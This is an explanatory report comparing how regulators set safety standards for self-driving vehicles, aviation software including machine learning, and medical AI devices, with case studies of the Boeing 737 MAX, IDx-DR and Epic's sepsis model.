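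People who thought the careful and competent standard too low argued that it implied accepting the current number of deaths. They also expected the public to forgive machines less readily than people. One suggestion was that self-driving vehicles should be ten times safer than human drivers, and another was that they should react in less than 1.6 seconds, the time that courts reportedly consider reasonable for a human driver. Supporters of the standard called it realistic and warned that a higher one would raise costs, slow deployment and discourage investment. A few doubted that anyone could measure a higher standard.

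Respondents disagreed more sharply about which data companies should report. Most of those who answered the question wanted the annual report to compare collision or casualty statistics, and many wanted it to include near misses too. Several industry respondents objected that near misses were neither useful nor practical for evaluating an automated driving system. Another respondent noted that nobody collects equivalent data on human drivers. A regulator therefore couldn't compare near misses directly with those of human drivers, but it could still track whether one company's near misses were rising from month to month.

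Industry respondents also questioned the comparison with human drivers itself. They preferred to rely on the safety case that the UN regulation requires. Critics replied that this approach gave too much weight to documents written by the manufacturer, and some contrasted it with the independent scrutiny of new medicines.

Several organisations wanted numerical measures of safety, though not necessarily a national crash-rate target. APIL, which represents injury lawyers, called for clear, objective safety metrics. ITS UK (2025), the trade association for transport technology, wanted each safety case to include a quantitative risk profile benchmarked against human drivers. It also suggested comparing a vehicle's reaction time and hazard response with those of the best drivers.

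After the draft appeared, ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) called the principles a "strong and sensible foundation" but argued that they needed clear definitions, objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence. This is compatible with the government's objections to a crash-rate target, since a company can measure reaction times or braking distances before its vehicles have driven millions of miles. CIHT, the professional body for highways and transport, goes further and wants self-driving vehicles to demonstrate a significant reduction in deaths and serious injuries, which small pilots cannot prove.

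### How an examiner might assess a car

The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which runs Britain's driving tests, has worked with the Vehicle Certification Agency on a way to assess how automated vehicles behave. The method applies the framework that examiners use for human drivers. Officials will use it first when companies apply to run commercial pilots, and the government expects it to support authorisation later.

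In the ordinary driving test, an examiner watches the candidate on public roads and records each fault as minor, serious or dangerous. A candidate passes with no more than 15 minor faults and no serious or dangerous ones. The examiner uses judgement to classify each fault, but the pass mark is a number. The consultation does not give a pass mark for automated vehicles, but one could be set in the same way.

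To test the third principle, on hazards, an examiner could send the car past a row of parked vans and note whether it slows down and leaves room for an opening door, and how it responds when a pedestrian appears. The examiner could repeat the run in rain or at dusk to cover the fourth principle. A simulation could then vary the pedestrian's speed and position thousands of times. Each of these checks can have a measured result even though the principle contains no number.

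The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more demanding reference point for systems that keep a car in its lane. It defines a careful and competent driver as someone skilled enough to enter the training programme for Dutch driving examiners, and it compares the system's behaviour with several categories drawn from human driving standards. This definition refers to a real group of people whom an authority could test, but it would not establish how often they crash.

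### The UN regulation

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, adopted two parallel texts on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a separate agreement that includes the United States, and each country has to bring it into its own law. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith expect Canada to update its vehicle standards in the coming years (*First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

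Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified its member countries of the text on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

Both texts cover systems that do all the driving, including those that can ask a human to take over. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must have an audited safety management system and submit a safety case showing that the automated driving system is free from unreasonable risk. The evidence comes from simulation, which can repeat a rare hazard thousands of times; track tests, which show how a real car behaves in a controlled version of that hazard; and driving on real roads, which may expose problems that nobody thought to simulate.

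The approval authority examines this evidence. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, explains that authorities would assess whether the test environments were suitable and could demand demonstrations, audits or further tests. After approval, the manufacturer must report serious incidents and broader trends. Each vehicle must also record data relevant to safety, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

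The drafters chose this emphasis deliberately. According to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair explained that the drafts relied more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The wide scope of the rules probably helps to explain this choice. They apply to cars, buses and lorries, whether the vehicle has a motorway system with a driver on standby or drives with nobody inside. One crash rate could hardly suit all of these in every country. A regulator could set a different rate for each use, but the UN would then have to negotiate dozens of them.

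The general duties in the draft are qualitative, but some are strict. Under one clause, the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions". Read literally, this sets a limit of zero on collisions that the system causes. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and self-driving developers, quotes the clause in its comments to the American road safety regulator, NHTSA. It considers the limit unachievable because sensors can be blocked and a car needs some distance to stop. It would prefer a duty to avoid unreasonable risk, which would leave the authority to decide how many collisions are too many.

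The draft can also be very specific about process. The Alliance complains that the draft's rules on simulation cover the qualifications of individual staff but set no benchmark for "sufficient" validation. A company could therefore be unsure when it has tested enough.

### Whose careful driver?

The UN regulation uses almost the same standard as Britain. An automated system must be no less safe than a "competent and careful" human driver, a term the regulation does not define. Britain proposed an explanation in May 2026, and a later version appears in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Under this proposal, manufacturers would explain how they interpret and apply the standard, taking account of national differences. They could compare the system with a reference driver, a set of desired behaviours, or both, and no approach would be presumed better.

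Whether a self-driving car passes can depend on the reference driver it is compared with. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 30 metres in front of a car travelling at 30 miles per hour, and the car can brake at 7 metres per second squared. A driver who takes one second to react stops after about 26 metres and misses the pedestrian. A driver who takes 1.6 seconds needs about 34 metres and hits the pedestrian at roughly 17 miles per hour. A self-driving car that hits the pedestrian at 10 miles per hour does better than the slower driver but worse than the quicker one. If each manufacturer can choose its own reference driver, two authorities could approve cars of quite different ability under the same regulation.

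Authorities can reduce this risk by questioning a manufacturer's choice, and countries can add detail of their own. China told the UN working party that its national regulation builds on the draft but has additional and more detailed provisions. A new UN working group meets in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the agenda published by GlobalAutoRegs includes safety performance indicators and the assessment of competent and careful driving. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (FIA, 2026) describes the rules as the beginning of a framework, not definitive validation of the technology.

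Numerical criteria are possible in such a framework. ETSC, a European road safety group, commented on draft European rules that would use accident data to set acceptance criteria, meaning the level of safety a system must reach. It wanted the criteria to use recent data from the same area and type of service, and to require more safety than human drivers currently achieve there. It warned that using old national averages could make some places more dangerous. ETSC was referring to automated valet parking, for which a national crash rate is clearly the wrong comparison.

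### Why American law needs something more objective

The United States helped draft the UN texts but would have difficulty copying them into its vehicle standards. American law requires federal motor vehicle safety standards to be objective. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so they must be able to determine in advance whether a vehicle complies, and NHTSA must be able to check the result with a repeatable test. "As safe as a competent and careful driver" gives neither a procedure to follow.

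NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked whether the global regulation would conflict with existing American standards. The Alliance supported the UN vote but replied that several provisions would conflict. It objected that the "competent and careful" standard has no defined baseline and no method for showing equivalence. It also argued that a duty to obey traffic rules could not be a federal standard, because states and cities write those rules and often leave room for judgement. It said federal standards should govern vehicle performance rather than how a company manages its engineers.

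Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation that tests products, also told NHTSA that the human comparison was insufficient without objective criteria. The Alliance doubts that outside reviewers can remove the subjectivity from a safety case, but Consumer Reports wants independent experts or NHTSA to assess every safety case, because without review the manufacturer is vouching for itself. It also wants companies to report the miles their systems drive.

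A standard can be objective without setting a crash-rate target, and neither organisation asked for such a target. The Alliance instead proposes performance metrics and acceptance criteria for particular scenarios. In a December 2024 survey by Consumer Reports, 79% of American adults supported a "vision test" to show that a self-driving vehicle can detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human driver. Either approach would be easier to repeat than a judgement about careful driving, but both measure proxies for safety, and a company could tune its software to the chosen scenarios.

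The United States does not yet have a federal standard of this kind for driving ability. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examined how 81 existing standards apply to unconventional vehicles, including automated ones, but those standards cover the vehicle itself, not how well it drives. NHTSA plans a rulemaking on automated driving performance (RIN 2127-AM99), aimed at repeatable tests and metrics. For now, the agency mainly acts after vehicles are on the road.

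Congress has considered an approach closer to the UN's. The SELF DRIVE Act, a 2026 bill, would require developers to have a safety case. Critics complain that developers would not have to submit it routinely, so NHTSA might not see a company's safety case until after a crash. Under the UN regulation, an authority examines the safety case before granting approval.

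## How does aviation certify software when its failure-rate target cannot be tested?

For decades, aviation authorities have required that a failure likely to destroy a large aircraft happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can use records of past failures to estimate how often a pump or a circuit board will break. They have no comparable way to estimate how often flight software will go wrong, so the authorities mainly check how the developer wrote it.

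### Where the one-in-a-billion target comes from

The rule itself, numbered 25.1309 in both the American and European codes, says only that catastrophic failures must be "extremely improbable". The number comes from official guidance by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The guidance starts from older airliners, which had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, with aircraft systems causing about a tenth of them. A new design should do no worse, so all its systems together may cause one serious accident per ten million hours. The guidance then assumes, by its own account arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and gives each an equal share:

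10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The manufacturer lists the aircraft's functions, works out what would happen if each one failed or acted when it should not, and classifies the effect by severity. The class determines the permitted failure rate, which is higher for less severe effects. It normally also determines how strictly the developer must apply DO-178C, the industry standard for aircraft software.

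| Class | Typical effect | Highest rate per flight hour | Software level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | A few deaths or serious injuries, or a crew that may not cope | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |

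Engineers can reach very low hardware failure rates by duplicating parts. If two hydraulic systems fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The guidance also forbids any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

### Why testing cannot establish the rate

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long such a test would take. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than the ordinary target of one in a billion per hour. A single copy would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. For the ordinary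 target, 95% confidence requires three billion failure-free hours, which a fleet of 10,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a century to complete. The developer would also have to leave the software unchanged throughout.

Butler and Finelli then examined two shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears, plot the falling failure rate, and extend the line. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, each repair to one program cut its failure rate by about three-quarters. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

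The other shortcut is to use redundancy, as hydraulic systems do. Three teams write separate versions of the program, and the aircraft follows the majority. If each version gives a wrong answer once in a million runs, the program runs every second, and the versions fail independently, two of them will be wrong at the same moment only about once in 100 million hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. A developer cannot rule this out by testing, because joint failures could be frequent enough to miss the target but too rare to show up in a century of tests.

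Slow systems are an exception. If a program handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the developer could finish testing in about 16 months. Flight controls process ten or more inputs every second, so this exception doesn't apply to them. Butler and Finelli saw only two options, accepting a less demanding target or giving up on measuring software reliability by experiment, and they liked neither.

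### What DO-178C asks for instead

Aviation kept its failure-rate target but gave up measuring software against it. EASA explains that safety assessments treat only hardware as subject to random failure, and that "the reliability of a given piece of software is not quantified per se". DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting software reliability from development data because, according to a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the available methods did not produce results "in which confidence can be placed". Other industries have been less strict. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing even for its most critical software, while recognising that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

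A developer using DO-178C has to trace each requirement to the code that implements it. For example, a requirement might be to warn the pilots when two airspeed readings differ by more than 5 knots for 5 seconds. The developer breaks this down into detailed requirements, writes code for each, and records which lines implement which requirement. The developer also has to explain or remove any line that serves no requirement. Testers then check each requirement, including boundary cases (a difference lasting 4.9 seconds should produce no warning), and measure how much of the code their tests ran.

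How thorough the tests must be depends on the software level. At level C the tests must run every statement. At level B they must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false. At level A they must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a warning that depends on three conditions, that takes at least four tests. Someone other than the author must carry out 30 of the 71 level A objectives, compared with 18 of the 69 at level B.

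The permitted failure rate for a catastrophic hazard is a hundred times lower than for a hazardous one, but the software standard adds only two objectives and a dozen independent checks for the catastrophic case. Nobody has shown that this extra work makes software a hundred times more reliable, and Butler and Finelli's reasoning implies that it cannot be shown. The software levels are a judgement about how much care each hazard requires. The good safety record of airliners gives some support to that judgement, but it also reflects redundant equipment and trained pilots.

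### How machine learning breaks the trail

A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, so there is no such trail. Engineers can require a camera system to find the runway, but they cannot write out what a runway looks like in every light and from every angle. The network's behaviour depends on millions of weights, and nobody can match each one to a requirement. Measuring code coverage is almost pointless, because a typical network does the same arithmetic on every image. Testing it on one photograph can exercise nearly all the code but reveal very little about how the network will handle the next one.

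The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) describes the difficulty as a lack of the engineering principles that guide traditional design. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that requirements may not fully describe how a learned system behaves, and that its behaviour cannot be separated from its data and training.

### EASA's learning assurance, step by step

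EASA's answer is "learning assurance", which extends the checks on software development to the data and the training. *CoDANN II* (2021), a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, a company developing vision systems for aircraft, describes it as a W-shaped process. Conventional development follows a V, down from requirements to code and back up through testing, and the W adds a second V for learning. The most detailed final guidance is Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning (March 2024). For a camera system that helps pilots find the runway, it would work roughly as follows.

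1. The developer assesses what could go wrong, assigns a criticality level, and defines the conditions in which the system will work, such as the weather, the light and the amount of camera blur.
2. It collects and labels images covering those conditions. One suggested check is to divide the conditions into small boxes (dusk, light rain, steep approach) and count the images in each.
3. It splits the images into three separate sets, for training, for tuning and for the final test. For safety-related uses, the test set must share no images with the other two.
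4. Before training, it chooses the type of model, the measures of performance and the levels it will accept. It must also put a bound on how much worse the model could perform in flight than in development.
5. It trains the model and runs the final test. If the model fails and the developer makes changes, the test images may no longer be independent, and it may need new ones.
6. It checks the model in fog and snow, with noisy sensors, on images from outside the intended conditions, and on images designed to fool it.
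7. It converts the model to run on the aircraft's computer, applies ordinary software assurance to that code, and repeats the performance test.
8. In service, it records data and compares them with limits set in advance. The model must not continue to learn in flight.

The bound in step 4 is particularly hard to provide. One formula in the guidance limits the gap *G* between the error rate in training and the error rate in operation:

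*G* < √{[*d* ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)] / *N*}

Here *N* is the number of training examples, *d* measures how complicated a pattern the model can fit, and *δ* is the chance that the bound is wrong. If *d* is one million, *N* is 100 million images and *δ* is 5%, the gap could be as large as 23 percentage points. Reducing that maximum to one point would take about 120 billion images. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose to be useful for neural networks without an unreasonable amount of data.

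The alternative is a large independent test, which has the same problem that Butler and Finelli identified. A system that made no mistakes on a million independent images could still have an error rate as high as three in a million, at 95% confidence. At ten images a second, that is a mistake about every nine hours. Software that compares successive images could catch many of these mistakes, unless the network makes the same one several times in a row.

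Learning assurance therefore brings back some of the measurement that aviation gave up for ordinary software. Where a safety assessment needs a failure probability, EASA wants the developer to derive a cautious estimate from the model's test performance. It acknowledges that relating test performance to failure probability is difficult and needs more research.

This problem may be manageable for less critical functions. Issue 02 excludes machine learning from levels A and B because there is little operating experience and no accepted method yet for some of the hardest objectives. Level C permits one failure in 100,000 hours. Demonstrating that rate would take about 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 test systems could complete in about four months. According to SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the industry standard ED-324/ARP6983 also covers airborne systems only up to level C, though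 it goes one level higher than EASA for air traffic software.

Most of EASA's objectives are broad and contain no pass mark. The developer defines the acceptable performance levels and must justify them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA also does not specify which tools or processes to use, so how to meet the objectives remains open.

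### The rules in 2026

EASA's concept paper is guidance, but it can become binding on a particular project. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition for smaller aeroplanes, requires applicants to meet every applicable objective in the first issue of the concept paper.

EASA is still developing general rules for AI. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness. EASA says the proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and should maintain the current level of safety. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes it as the first step in a longer rulemaking task, with a second proposal planned for 2026. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows this phase of work running until 2027.

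In June 2026 EASA also released a draft Issue 03 of the concept paper. EASA (2026) says the draft adds coverage of reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations in which the human is remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August, and in September EASA still described both texts as proposals.

The FAA has taken a less detailed approach, and its roadmap has no equivalent of EASA's list of objectives. An FAA (2024) presentation lists principles including using existing regulation as far as possible, proceeding in small steps and not personifying AI. The FAA also distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which keep adapting. Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the FAA's warning that learning systems may adapt in ways that weaken their original safety. Unmanned Airspace reported that the FAA expected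 to ask applicants to disclose any use of AI early and agree a route to certification, and to take part directly in AI projects because of their novelty.

### The judgements behind the Boeing 737 MAX

All of these regimes depend on somebody classifying the hazard correctly, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when they do not. Its flight-control function MCAS, which was conventional software without machine learning, moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. False readings from a single sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. The software did what its designers had specified, so checking the code more thoroughly against its requirements would not have prevented the crashes.

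Boeing had classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, two classes below catastrophic. In their 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash, Indonesia's accident investigators found that this classification spared Boeing the more rigorous analysis required for hazardous and catastrophic failures and made relying on one sensor seem acceptable. If Boeing had classified the failure as catastrophic, the ban on single points of failure would have ruled out that design, regardless of the sensor's failure rate.

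The classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and begin to correct it within about four seconds. Indonesian investigators noted that Boeing's assumptions about pilots followed industry guidelines, though they proved wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the tail movement but not the sensor fault that would cause it, so the test pilots did not face the other warnings that the fault set off in the real cockpits. A US House committee's 2020 report disclosed that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

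The FAA was poorly placed to notice any of this because it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. During development, Boeing increased the tail movement that MCAS could command at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing the change, and that key FAA certification engineers did not know about it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently.

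Hazard classification matters even more for machine learning under EASA's 2024 guidance. A developer who persuades the authority that a hazard is "major" instead of "hazardous" gets a failure limit a hundred times looser, and can use a neural network where the guidance would otherwise exclude one. As with MCAS, developers will often argue for the lower class on the grounds that the pilot can step in. EASA now warns authorities that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Authorities could reasonably ask for evidence of how quickly ordinary pilots respond when the system fails without warning.

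## What must medical AI prove before approval, and does its performance hold in use?

Diagnostic software makes mistakes often enough for a developer to count them in a trial of a few hundred patients. Medical regulators can therefore ask for performance measurements that aviation authorities cannot get for flight software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks some companies for them, but most AI devices reach American hospitals because they resemble a device already on sale. European and British law require adequate performance but set no numerical threshold.

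### Routes to the American market

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines the route a company takes.

| Route | Typical device | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Moderate risk, similar to a device already on sale | "Substantial equivalence" to the earlier device |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with nothing similar on sale | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, given controls that the FDA writes for the new type |
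| Premarket approval | Highest risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness from the device's own evidence, usually including clinical trials |

By July 2025 the FDA had authorised over 1,200 AI devices, according to TechTarget, and nearly all of them took the 510(k) route. On this route, a company names an existing device with the same intended use, called the predicate. If the new device works differently, the company must show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and that the device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. The standard therefore depends on the predicate, and is easier to meet when the predicate is mediocre.

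The evidence for software that marks suspicious spots on a scan might be a test on a few hundred archived scans, or a study in which radiologists read the same scans with and without the software. The 510(k) route does not require a company to test its device prospectively on patients (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*).

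This saves a lot of money when a company makes a small change to a well-studied product. But small differences can add up, because each cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next. In 2023 Muehlematter and colleagues traced these chains in *The Lancet Digital Health* and found that more than a third of cleared AI devices descended directly from a predicate that contained no AI.

### IDx-DR, a trial with pass marks

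Diabetes can damage the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and early treatment prevents much of the resulting blindness. IDx-DR analyses photographs of the retina to determine whether a clinic should refer the patient to an eye specialist. In April 2018 it became the first AI system that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image. The FDA reviewed it through the De Novo route, and its maker, IDx, ran a trial with pass marks set in advance.

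*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial of IDx-DR, in which ten primary care practices enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for the software after four hours of training. A specialist photographer then took wider, better pictures of the same eyes, and three expert readers in Wisconsin graded these without seeing the software's output. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and kept the company from seeing the trial results until the end.

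The pass marks, which IDx had discussed with the FDA, were a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the system correctly clears) above 82.5%. The software found 173 of the 198 people with more than mild retinopathy and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%. The FDA's summary, which the consultancy Innolitics republishes in *IDx-DR*, gives the unadjusted figures of 87.4% and 89.5%.

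The 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could easily be below 85%. The trial's formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. To prove a sensitivity above 85% with 97.5% confidence, the software would have had to detect disease in about 179 of the 198 patients who had it. A system with a true sensitivity of 87.2% would need a trial with roughly 2,000 diseased patients to have a good chance of proving that its sensitivity exceeds 85%.

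The result also leaves out 73 people who completed the trial. Forty had no complete expert grading, and the software could not grade the photographs of the other 33, ten of whom had the disease. If those ten count as misses, sensitivity drops to 83%, just below the pass mark. Counting them this way is harsh, because under the labelling, clinics should retest or refer anyone who gets no result, but it shows how much a narrow pass can depend on which participants are counted.

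### The pass mark was not in the regulation

When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it also wrote rules for all later retinal diagnostic software. Companies must measure sensitivity, specificity and predictive values under the expected conditions of use, report confidence intervals, and provide training for operators. The rules set no minimum for any of these measures, and the 85% figure was specific to one company's trial.

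A competitor could therefore agree on different figures. AEYE-DS, which the FDA cleared in 2022, had pass marks of 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity, according to Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*. Its sensitivity mark was three percentage points lower than that of IDx-DR, which makes the same kind of decision about the same disease. In a study of 531 people, AEYE-DS scored 93.0% for sensitivity and 91.4% for specificity, so it would have passed under either set of marks.

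IDx-DR's authorisation created a new category under the 510(k) route, with IDx-DR as the predicate, according to BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy*. Its maker has since used that route for its own updates. For one modified version, according to Innolitics, the company stated that the changes did not affect clinical performance and referred back to the 2018 trial. For version 2.3, which the FDA cleared in 2022, the company ran the new software on data from the same trial, and Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* lists a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.1%.

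Reusing the photographs is a good way to check that an update has not broken anything, since both versions are tested on the same patients. It cannot show how well the update works on patients seen since 2017. Developers also learn which images the old version got wrong, and may raise the score on those images more than they improve the software's accuracy on other patients.

### From a correct diagnosis to better health

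Sensitivity and specificity measure the software's agreement with expert readers, which is a surrogate for the outcomes patients care about. For the software to save anyone's sight, the patient has to take the test, the software has to find the disease, the patient has to attend the referral appointment, and the treatment has to work. The IDx-DR trial measured only how accurately the software detected the disease.

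The number of people tested may matter more than the accuracy of the test. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations, according to Abràmoff and colleagues. If 100 people have retinopathy, a test with 87% sensitivity finds 87 of them if they all take it at their ordinary clinic, while a perfect examination finds 50 if only half attend. In three earlier studies, ophthalmologists found between 33% and 73% of cases, measured against the same reference standard.

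A randomised trial called ACCESS tested this advantage in young people with diabetes. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* notes that everyone offered the AI test completed screening, compared with about a fifth of those referred to a specialist in the usual way. A higher completion rate is much closer to a health benefit than an accuracy figure is, though the trial did not measure whether participants kept their sight.

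The usefulness of a positive result also depends on how common the disease is. Nearly a quarter of the people in the IDx-DR trial had it, partly because the researchers sought out patients with poorly controlled blood sugar. About 27% of the positive results were false alarms. In a clinic where one patient in ten has the disease, the same software would find 87 cases among 1,000 people, miss 13 and raise 84 false alarms, so about half of its referrals would be unnecessary.

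IDx-DR also does not test for other eye diseases. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the software gave six of them a negative result. The labelling includes a warning that the test does not screen for glaucoma, but a patient told that the eye test was clear could reasonably skip the full examination.

Researchers can measure outcomes directly when they have enough patients. The Swedish MASAI trial randomised more than 100,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. In its final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, cancers appeared between screening rounds in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Such cancers are often ones that screening missed. Radiologists also had 44% fewer scans to read with AI. The trial took years and needed a national screening programme. Few companies could afford such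 a trial for each product, and no American approval route requires one for moderate-risk software.

### Good practice and planned updates

Regulators also rely on principles about how companies develop software. In 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published ten principles of good machine learning practice. Under these principles, developers should keep training and test data independent, use data that represent the intended patients, test the performance of the clinician and the software together, and monitor models after release. The principles set no numerical thresholds, so a reviewer must judge whether, for example, 4% Asian participants is enough to represent the intended patients.

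Updates are harder to regulate, because a company can retrain a model every month but cannot wait for a new clearance each time. IDx-DR's authorisation included a protocol that defined which changes were large enough to require a new 510(k) application. In December 2022 Congress created a broader version, the predetermined change control plan, in which a company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what could go wrong. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can release the updates it covers without applying again. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024.

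A plan usually turns a broad duty into numbers. Suppose a company wants to adapt its software to a second camera. The plan might let it release the new version if sensitivity on 1,000 fresh images is no more than two percentage points below that of the current version. The company proposes the figure and the FDA decides whether to accept it. If each version only has to come within two points of the one before, ten updates could lower sensitivity by 20 points without breaking the plan. Comparing every version with the original would limit the total drop to two points.

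### European and British law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires devices to "achieve the performance intended by their manufacturer" and to carry only risks that are acceptable when weighed against the benefits. The manufacturer therefore sets its own target. A company that claims 80% sensitivity must support this with clinical evidence. For most diagnostic software, a notified body (an organisation a government has designated to check devices) then reviews the claim. It judges whether the evidence is sound and whether 80% is good enough given the alternatives, and two notified bodies could reach different answers.

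The AI Act adds duties for AI in devices that need this outside check. The system must have an "appropriate level of accuracy", but the Act does not specify what that level is. The manufacturer must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how its accuracy was measured. The Act also requires risk management, suitable data and human oversight. The EU has moved to delay these duties.

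In Britain the MHRA applies regulations from 2002, which have a similar structure and also contain no accuracy figures. The regulations put much software in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers declare their own compliance. The MHRA plans to move much of this software into higher classes. Since June 2025 manufacturers have had stronger duties to monitor devices after sale, and must report serious incidents within 15 days in most cases, down from 30.

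The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a programme where it works with companies and hospitals on products that fit the existing rules badly. One of the first products was a service that monitors other companies' AI inside hospitals. In September 2025 the agency set up a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in healthcare. So far, the MHRA has mostly applied general duties before sale and put more weight on monitoring afterwards.

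### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is hard to recognise early. Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, built a model that gives each hospital patient a regularly updated sepsis score. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it without FDA clearance, because software that supports a clinician's decision can fall outside medical device law. The FDA stated in 2022 that software for time-critical conditions such as sepsis usually counts as a device, though it loosened its broader guidance on decision support in January 2026.

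In 2021 Wong and colleagues published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, using 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They reported an area under the curve of 0.63. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents.

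At the alert level that Michigan used, the model flagged 18% of stays but caught only 33% of the sepsis cases. Clinicians would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis, the model flagged only 183 whom clinicians had not given timely antibiotics. Epic replied that it advises customers to tune the model to their hospital, and that the researchers had not done so.

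A later study of about 77,000 stays at the same hospital, by Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) in *NEJM AI*, suggests why the developer's figures looked so much better. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time using scores from any point in the stay, 62% using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% using only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's accuracy apparently came from data on doctors' own actions. A test that ignores timing can therefore give software credit for flagging cases that staff already suspect.

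In 2022 Epic released a new version that hospitals train on their own patients' data. This should help with differences between hospitals, but each hospital now runs a different model, so no single accuracy figure can certify the product and each hospital needs its own test.

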